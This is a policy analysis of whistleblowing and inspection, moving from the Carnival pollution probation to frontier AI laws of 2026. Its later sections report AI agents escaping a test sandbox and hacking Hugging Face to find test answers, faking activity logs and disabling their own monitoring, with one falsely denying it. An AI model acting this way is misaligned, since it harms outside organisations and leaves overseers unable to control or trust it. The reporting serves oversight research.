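Company auditors, outside auditors and government inspectors all examined the ship during those eight years without detecting the dumping. Inspectors see a ship in port, but the dumping happens at sea, so they rely on the ship's log and what the crew tell them. According to the charges, Princess had a false log ready at twelve Coast Guard inspections between May 2010 and September 2013. The engine-room crew, however, can see the pipe and photograph it.

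US law pays them for the information. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018), a court may give up to half of a criminal fine for ship pollution to the person whose information led to the conviction. Unlike the SEC's programme, the law sets no minimum. The award can also be much less than half of the total penalty, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) shows. The $40 million consisted of $10 million for community service and $30 million in fines, divided as follows:

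| Charge | Fine | Counts towards the award |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy (one count) | $27 million | No |
| False records under ship-pollution law (four counts) | $2 million | Yes |
| Obstruction (two counts) | $1 million | No |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* confirms that the engineer received $1 million. This was the legal maximum, half of $2 million, but only 2.5% of what the company paid. Under the SEC's 10% minimum, a whistleblower would have received at least $4 million from a $40 million penalty.

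More than half of US prosecutions over this equipment start with a whistleblower, according to a Justice Department figure in Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012). The law firm Pollock Cohen reports that whistleblowers were involved in 76% of successful ship-pollution cases from 1993 to 2017. Neither figure shows how much the awards contribute. Crews would supply much of the evidence even without them, because inspectors have few other ways to find out about violations.

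The crowding-out objection also applies to shipping. Shipping companies have a "designated person ashore" to whom crew can report safety and pollution problems. According to the column in Maritime Professional, some crew members may wait for a US port call to claim an award, and a few had gathered information for months. The Princess engineer doesn't fit this description, since he complained on board and left the ship in a British port within days of the August discharge.

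### Five years of probation

The sentence covered every ship in the parent company, Carnival Corporation, that sailed to US ports, 75 of them by April 2018. Carnival had to follow a detailed environmental plan and pay for an outside auditing firm to inspect the ships. It also had to pay for a court-appointed monitor, the lawyer Steven Solow, who examined how the company was run and reported to the judge and the probation office. Carnival had proposed Solow as the first of its three choices, but it then tried to limit his scope, budget and visits to ships, according to the U.S. *Government's Final Status Report* (2022).

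In the first year, the Court Appointed Monitor (2018) knew of no Carnival ship on which the crew had repeated the original crime of bypassing the equipment to dump oily waste and falsifying the log. Carnival had installed locks and seals and trained its staff. But the monitor also counted violations that a check for that crime alone would have missed: four cases of falsified records and more than 55 prohibited discharges or emissions that he traced to poor voyage planning.

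From about June 2017, Carnival also secretly sent teams to its ships to find and fix problems before the auditors arrived. When this came to light in December, the judge told the company to stop. A second secret programme began around 9 December, within days of the first one ending, and ran until March 2018. Regulators normally want companies to fix problems, but here one purpose was to avoid bad findings, and the auditors saw ships in better condition than usual. The manager in charge of the environmental plan did not know about the second programme, which suggests he had little authority.

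Carnival also tried to change the definition of a serious failure to exclude problems that the company had found before the auditor did and had fixed. After the government refused, a Carnival official who had retired from the Coast Guard asked former colleagues there to support the company's position.

In March 2019 the probation office asked the court to revoke probation. Carnival's chairman and chief executive both missed a hearing on 10 April, where the judge said she was considering barring the company's ships from US ports. Both men were in court on 3 June, when the company admitted six violations. The company paid another $20 million, agreed to 15 more audits a year and faced penalties of up to $10 million a day if it missed deadlines for restructuring its compliance staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*.

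Seitz writes that only the threat to close the ports secured the leaders' personal involvement, and that the fines alone had limited effect. Carnival paid $61 million in three penalties, including $1 million in 2022. Before the pandemic it earned $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or $8 million to $11 million a day, so the penalties together equalled about a week's profit. Seitz also considers closing the ports impractical, as excluding a big hospital chain would be.

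She therefore used other kinds of pressure. She made the chairman and chief executive attend every quarterly hearing and explain themselves, let employees around the world listen by telephone, and published the monitor's reports.

### The investigation office

In his first report, the Court Appointed Monitor called Carnival's internal investigations "critically flawed". In one case, an engineer on another ship had tampered with pollution equipment. The company's own investigators were nearby and ready to investigate, but were asked not to. Carnival instead hired a consultant, who devoted much of his report to the monitor's activities.

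Carnival created a new investigations unit in the second year, the Miami Herald reported. In October 2021, more than two years later, the monitor and the auditor found that investigators still lacked independence. Carnival restricted what they could investigate, and the operations departments reviewed and delayed reports on their own work. At least once, an executive who was the subject of hotline allegations was invited to comment on the draft report about them. An employee who knew this would have had good reason to stay silent.

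On 7 January 2022 Princess pleaded guilty to violating its probation again by failing to maintain an independent investigation office. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*, the company paid $1 million and had to let the office start its own investigations, decide their scope and report directly to a committee of the board. The deal also restricted management's power to remove the head of the office. Missed deadlines would cost $100,000 a day, rising to $500,000 a day after ten days.

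A fine alone in 2017 would not have exposed these weaknesses. On paper the company had investigators, procedures and a hotline, and outsiders found the weaknesses only by reading the investigation reports and asking employees about them. Outside scrutiny was also needed on waste. Carnival's engineers had warned that crews were letting other rubbish get into the food waste that ships discharge at sea, but the company acted only after the auditors looked inside the tanks. Over five years the auditors carried out 151 ship audits and 31 shore audits and recorded 1,011 findings, all but twenty of which had been closed or otherwise resolved by the end.

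### Whether the company changed

The Court Appointed Monitor (2022) reported that use of the hotline and other internal channels generally rose during probation, and took this as a sign of a better culture. The number of reports alone could not show that, but the monitor's expert also surveyed more than 75,000 employees in 2018 and 2019 and more than 55,000 in 2021, and the improved scores support the monitor's interpretation. However, the scores stayed at the second-lowest of five levels, and many employees still did not feel able to speak up, often because they feared retaliation.

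By 2021, a report to the hotline could lead to action by the court. In August of that year, someone used it to report conditions on the new ship Mardi Gras. In October the chairman told the court that he had visited the ship and that relations on board "couldn't be more open". The investigation of the hotline report found crew members bagging treated sewage by hand, day and night, in a room that reached 100°F and that they once had to evacuate because of toxic gas. The judge ordered the company to produce a plan to fix the problem. She thought the fact-finding was better than in the past, though the investigation report still called some claims unsubstantiated when its own evidence supported them.

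The Court Appointed Monitor did not see employees become less frank with him after the judge began publishing his reports in 2019, although companies often argue that publication has this effect. If anything, employees seemed more willing to talk to him, because they could see that their concerns reached the top without their names attached. He thinks publication may also have encouraged them to use the company's own reporting channels.

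One Carnival cruise line resembles a comparison group because it stopped sailing to US ports and was therefore no longer covered by the probation. In the second survey, its culture appeared to have weakened, while the culture of the lines under supervision had improved. Seitz calls this noteworthy but not conclusive. It is only one cruise line, and the reason it left US ports may also have affected its staff.

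The judge, the monitor and the prosecutors all credit supervision with the changes at Carnival. They may be right, but they were judging a probation they had carried out themselves, and they could not see what Carnival would have done without it. The pandemic halted most cruises for part of the period, which makes violations in different years hard to compare. Carnival was also an extreme case, with a string of earlier environmental convictions across its cruise lines. A company with a clean record might cooperate sooner, or it might be better at hiding violations.

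Carnival's history shows that a court-ordered programme can fail. After a conviction in 2002, the company agreed to a five-year environmental plan under court supervision. In 2004 a former compliance executive at one of its cruise lines pleaded guilty to sending false reports about an audit programme that did not exist. The dumping on the Caribbean Princess began in 2005, while the ship was still subject to the plan. The plan ended early, in August 2006, and one employee told the monitor that the company then "took their foot off the gas". In the last year of the second probation, which the law limited to five years, employees were asking whether the company would relax its efforts again.

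## Reporting channels and enforcement at frontier AI developers in 2026

Carnival had to build its investigation office after a criminal conviction, whereas California gave frontier AI developers their duties in advance. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. Also in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers, and much of what the public knows about these break-ins comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

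### Non-disparagement agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The terms resembled those of the severance agreements for which the SEC had fined NeuStar, but far more money was at stake for one person.

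In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept staff from speaking about the risks they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

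Companies then published some of their rules. In 2024, OpenAI released its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which describes an anonymous hotline and employees' right to contact government agencies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy, with a route to the board if the report concerned the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

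Outside assessments have mainly reviewed documents. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, out of seven companies, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publication lets employees and outsiders check the policy's terms, but not whether the hotline works. No one is publicly known to have field-tested AI developers' channels as Soltes did at listed companies.

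By September 2026, more than 1,000 people from leading AI companies had signed a public letter calling for slower development, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But joining 1,000 others in a letter about the industry's direction is much safer than accusing one's own manager of skipping a test.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows how hard retaliation is to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the accusation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns can tell who is right.

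### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026, the only companies publicly known to be frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies have probably passed the computing threshold since then, as models have grown.

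The broadest protection comes from combining SB 53 with California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. An engineer who learns that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report this as a violation of law, which it would not have been in 2024.

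Under California's SB 53, an employee who believes a model is dangerous but knows of no violation is protected only if she is a "covered employee". The law defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI notes that a court could read this as covering most staff who work on safety or information security, or only the few who work on catastrophic risk. An employee therefore has to guess which reading applies before she reports a concern.

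She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and the result of a "catastrophic risk". That is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
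- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If an engineer expects a model to help many unconnected criminals who will each kill one or two people, no single incident would pass the threshold, even if she expects 200 deaths in total. A cyberattack of any scale would not count under the second heading either if a person directs the model to carry it out. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

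SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. An earlier version of the bill included them, but late amendments removed them, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) criticises these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" fairly describes the position of a contractor who finds a dangerous ability while testing a model, but it is too strong for the law as a whole, which turned safety promises into duties and lets any employee report a breach of them.

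Under SB 53, covered employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not explicitly protect disclosure to journalists or the public, even in an emergency.

If a company punishes an employee for making a report, she has to show only that the report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. She can also ask a court for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and can recover her lawyer's fees if she wins. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The research on US state courts found that retaliation law improved workplace safety most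 clearly where dismissed workers could win large damages, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters much more than the fine.

### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires a large developer to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The developer must update the person who reported every month on the state of the investigation and any action taken, whereas Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies free to decide how to respond to complaints. The developer must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with an officer or director whom the report accuses. It must also notify covered employees of their rights, either through notices at work or once a year in writing.

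These rules address two problems that came up in other industries. Monthly updates make it harder for a company to leave a report unread for eight months, and an employee who receives updates with no substance learns early that she may need to report outside the company. Quarterly reports to directors make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint about his own project. Neither rule guarantees a competent investigation, and a company could send the same brief update every month.

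Anonymity may be difficult to maintain because the group entitled to use the channel can be small. If 12 people at a company knew about a failed test, a report describing it has at most 12 possible authors. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the author. It also finds that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identifies and dismisses her.

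SB 53's largest penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. It does not cover the reporting channel, which is in California's Labor Code, where fines are far smaller. Like section 301, SB 53 does not provide for anyone to test the channel.

### Reports to the state

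Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), death or injury after a loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

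Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company. The office receives both kinds of report through a confidential channel (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Both kinds, along with employees' reports to the attorney general, are exempt from California's public records law.

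Only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day, so one penalty is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable product. Several violations would cost more, and the publicity might cost more than the penalties.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

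New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that requires independent audits, which no other US jurisdiction does, according to Dunne (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
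|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower provisions in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

New York's whistleblower protections are stronger than the first row suggests. The RAISE Act has none, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes, but the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of danger to the public. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one who does the same work in San Francisco.

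The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, apart from a fee that cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires internal reporting processes, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. But the audit requirement refers to the section on safety frameworks, and a later section covers employee reports, so the law does not clearly require auditors to test the reporting channel, though they could do so as part of assessing internal controls.

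The shorter deadline in Illinois applies only to events that count as incidents. Illinois copied the four definitions of an incident in California's SB 53 almost word for word, so an event that isn't an incident under SB 53 usually won't be one under the Illinois law either.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects employees and contractors who report wrongdoing, and their relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection of relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to people who report violations of the act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion,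 the maximum is €300 million, roughly 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal whistleblower statute for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Courts have long experience with this wording because federal employees are already protected when they make such disclosures. The bill would also protect internal reports and bar agreements that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration.

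In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues compared them. They judged Grassley's bill the strongest and the amendment the most likely to get a vote.

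### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally block hacking switched off. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only connection to the internet was a service that fetches software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

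Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI published its account days later. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, 700 had joined the attack and some had faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California, according to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured. KQED adds that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

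But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. Agents that fake their logs to hide what they are doing look much like the fourth kind of incident, although a prosecutor would also have to show that the agents demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August, after Snow had testified. The office's reading may still be correct, but whether an incident meets the definition depends heavily on who interprets it and what evidence they have at the time.

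OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, although no law required it to, and it set the limits of their review. They could examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. The review therefore revealed much about the agents' behaviour but very little about whether employees had raised the alarm or managers had listened. Carnival's monitor could answer such questions because a court had given him access and the company could not negotiate a narrower task for him.

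Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Other disclosures in 2026

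Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models soon after OpenAI did. Such disclosures deserve some credit, since KQED could find no containment failures disclosed by other developers in July, and those developers may have had failures they did not report. But voluntary disclosure lets the company decide when to disclose and how much detail to give. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

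By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached a web portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's SB 53 would not have given Australia earlier notice, because ordinary incident reports go to the state's emergency office.

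Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to what SB 53 covers. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The denial was deception, and it seems to have happened in ordinary work rather than a test. Again, the law required a report only if the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Such reports are confidential, so the public would not know if OpenAI had filed one.

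Anthropic also gave METR access to internal data. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

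Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This suggests that an outside reviewer with access to internal data can get a company to correct its account, but Anthropic said it had acted on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to give METR access. It does require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and it forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A report that understated catastrophic risk could therefore be illegal, but a reasonable forecast made in good faith would not be, even if it turned out to be wrong.

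The European Commission can demand information from developers without waiting for them to report it. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe has the same gap as California, because the most serious incidents of 2026 began inside companies rather than in products on the market.

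### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour by models at that risk level, and that the group saw no sign that OpenAI had applied them.

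OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work this way. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute exposes a weakness in making companies' own promises binding. A vague framework is harder for employees and prosecutors to enforce than a precise one, because the company can argue about what it meant. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fear of penalties could therefore lead companies to promise less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped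 promises to pause development at certain danger points. Competition could explain these changes just as well as the law could.

After the attack on Hugging Face, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill for stronger rules and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

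California has little means of checking compliance itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. The expert should help the office judge tips about a model's behaviour.

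There are no public figures on how often employees use the internal channels. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, but it will include only those he has received and reviewed. Companies have to show internal reports to their directors but not to the state. If the first summary lists few reports, the internal channels may have solved most problems, or employees may have been afraid to report at all.

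### Securities law before and after a listing

Securities law gives AI employees a second source of protection, which changes when their employer sells shares to the public. In November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before such a sale. That document included the company's statement about the threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

A private company can also break securities law, for example by deceiving investors in a funding round. An employee who reports this to the SEC can qualify for an award, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects her from retaliation. The SEC's rule against agreements that impede whistleblowers applies to private employers too. According to the Washington Post, whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had violated that rule.

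Suppose an engineer at a private developer tells only her manager that the company gave investors false test results. Under *Digital Realty*, Dodd-Frank does not protect her, because she has not reported this to the SEC. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act generally does not either, because it covers companies with registered securities or a duty to file regular reports with the SEC. If she works in California, the state's general whistleblower law provides much of the missing protection, because it covers internal reports of suspected violations.

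Once a company's registration takes effect, it has to file regular reports, and section 806 then protects employees who report suspected securities fraud internally. Once its shares trade on an exchange, section 301 requires an anonymous channel that all employees can use for complaints about accounting and auditing. SB 53's channel is for covered employees and concerns catastrophic risk and violations of the act. A developer could run both channels through one hotline, but different legal protections would apply to the reports.

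Listing would also turn some safety failures into securities matters. If a company tells shareholders that every model passes certain tests before release, and an engineer knows that two models were released without those tests, she may have evidence of securities fraud, provided the tests matter to investors. She could report it to the SEC and perhaps earn an award. But securities law punishes deception, so if the company accurately tells shareholders that a model may be unsafe and releases it anyway, an employee who objects has nothing to report to the SEC.

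## Mechanisms that would plausibly carry over to frontier AI developers

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has yet measured how it changes behaviour inside AI developers. The case for using tools from other industries therefore rests on analogy, which holds only if the conditions that made a tool work there also exist at AI developers. Those conditions at least partly exist for regular inspections, a protected way for employees to report to a regulator, lower penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, and outside tests of the reporting channel.

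### Regular inspection

Short and Toffel found that plants were better at keeping their promises to police themselves where inspectors came often, and Shi found that hospitals facing more Medicare audits were more likely to buy compliance software. Frontier AI developers in the United States can usually choose their outside evaluators, limit what they ask or refuse to be evaluated, whereas these plants and hospitals had no such control over their inspectors or auditors.

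The only outside researchers to examine the attack on Hugging Face worked under tight limits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

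A company that chooses what an inspector sees can hide a lapse without lying. Suppose a developer promises to test every internal version of a model before staff use it, produces 60 versions in a year and skips the test for six. An inspector who picks 10 versions at random has a good chance of including at least one of the six:

1 − (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 68%

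If the developer picks the 10, the chance can be zero.

Other voluntary evaluations have gone deeper. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text the models produce while working through a problem. Evaluators who need a company's consent can evidently still criticise it in public. METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it cited gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

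In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One safeguard under discussion was having company staff watch the evaluators at work. If a colleague were in the room, an engineer would be unlikely to tell an evaluator that her manager had ignored a warning.

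The idea comes from nuclear power, where resident inspectors work for the regulator and the plant has no say in whether they stay. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that AI evaluators are much less independent, because many of them share staff and donors with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds that one set of conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators doesn't cover recent jobs at the company, past consulting or pending job offers. No such rules can remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back, which is a reason to find fewer problems. Medicare's auditors have the opposite incentive, because they earn more when they find errors.

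METR's criticism of Anthropic counts against the view that companies have fully captured their evaluators, though outsiders can't see any findings that an evaluator softened or dropped. Evaluators have also asked for many of the safeguards that Bak-Coleman wants. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for full editorial control and rules out payment that depends on the findings.

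Proposals differ on who should inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours accredited private auditors supervised by an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen company auditors since Sarbanes-Oxley. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body like the one that polices US stockbrokers, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal agency that can compel documents and testimony, like the one that investigates plane crashes (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). Their agency would act only after a serious incident, so it could not provide the regular visits that seem to have mattered at the plants.

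Illinois comes closest to regular inspection, with yearly audits starting in 2028. But according to METR (2026), the law has each developer hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the company. Medicare avoided this problem by assigning each auditor a region. A state could likewise assign auditors to developers and recover the cost through a levy, which would remove much of that incentive.

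How much access an inspector needs depends on the question. Goyal and her co-authors simulated audits of small models they had trained. When the auditor wanted to know whether a model treated two groups differently, asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. In another test, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its answer to the auditor's question, and access to the model's internal calculations was decisive. The experiments are too small to show how much access an audit of a frontier model would require, but they suggest that an inspector who cannot take a company's evidence on trust needs to do more than send the model questions and read its answers.

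To check self-policing, an inspector also needs to see how the company is run. Carnival's monitor found the weaknesses in the company's investigations by reading the files and talking to staff, and Brundage et al. would let auditors read governance records and interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on what the company tells the auditor. The top two are not yet feasible.

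The inference from plants and hospitals to frontier AI developers is fairly strong for questions that records can settle, such as whether a promised test took place or whether anybody investigated a complaint. It is weak for whether the resulting model is safe, because nobody has an agreed measure of that. An inspector on a ship, by contrast, can test whether the bilge water contains more than 15 parts per million of oil. An annual audit of an AI developer may also be out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims that the developer has made.

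### A protected route to a regulator

In Iwasaki's model, managers take an internal report seriously because the employee could otherwise go to a regulator. This threat has no effect if she cannot afford to report to one, believes her contract forbids it, or expects the regulator to do nothing.

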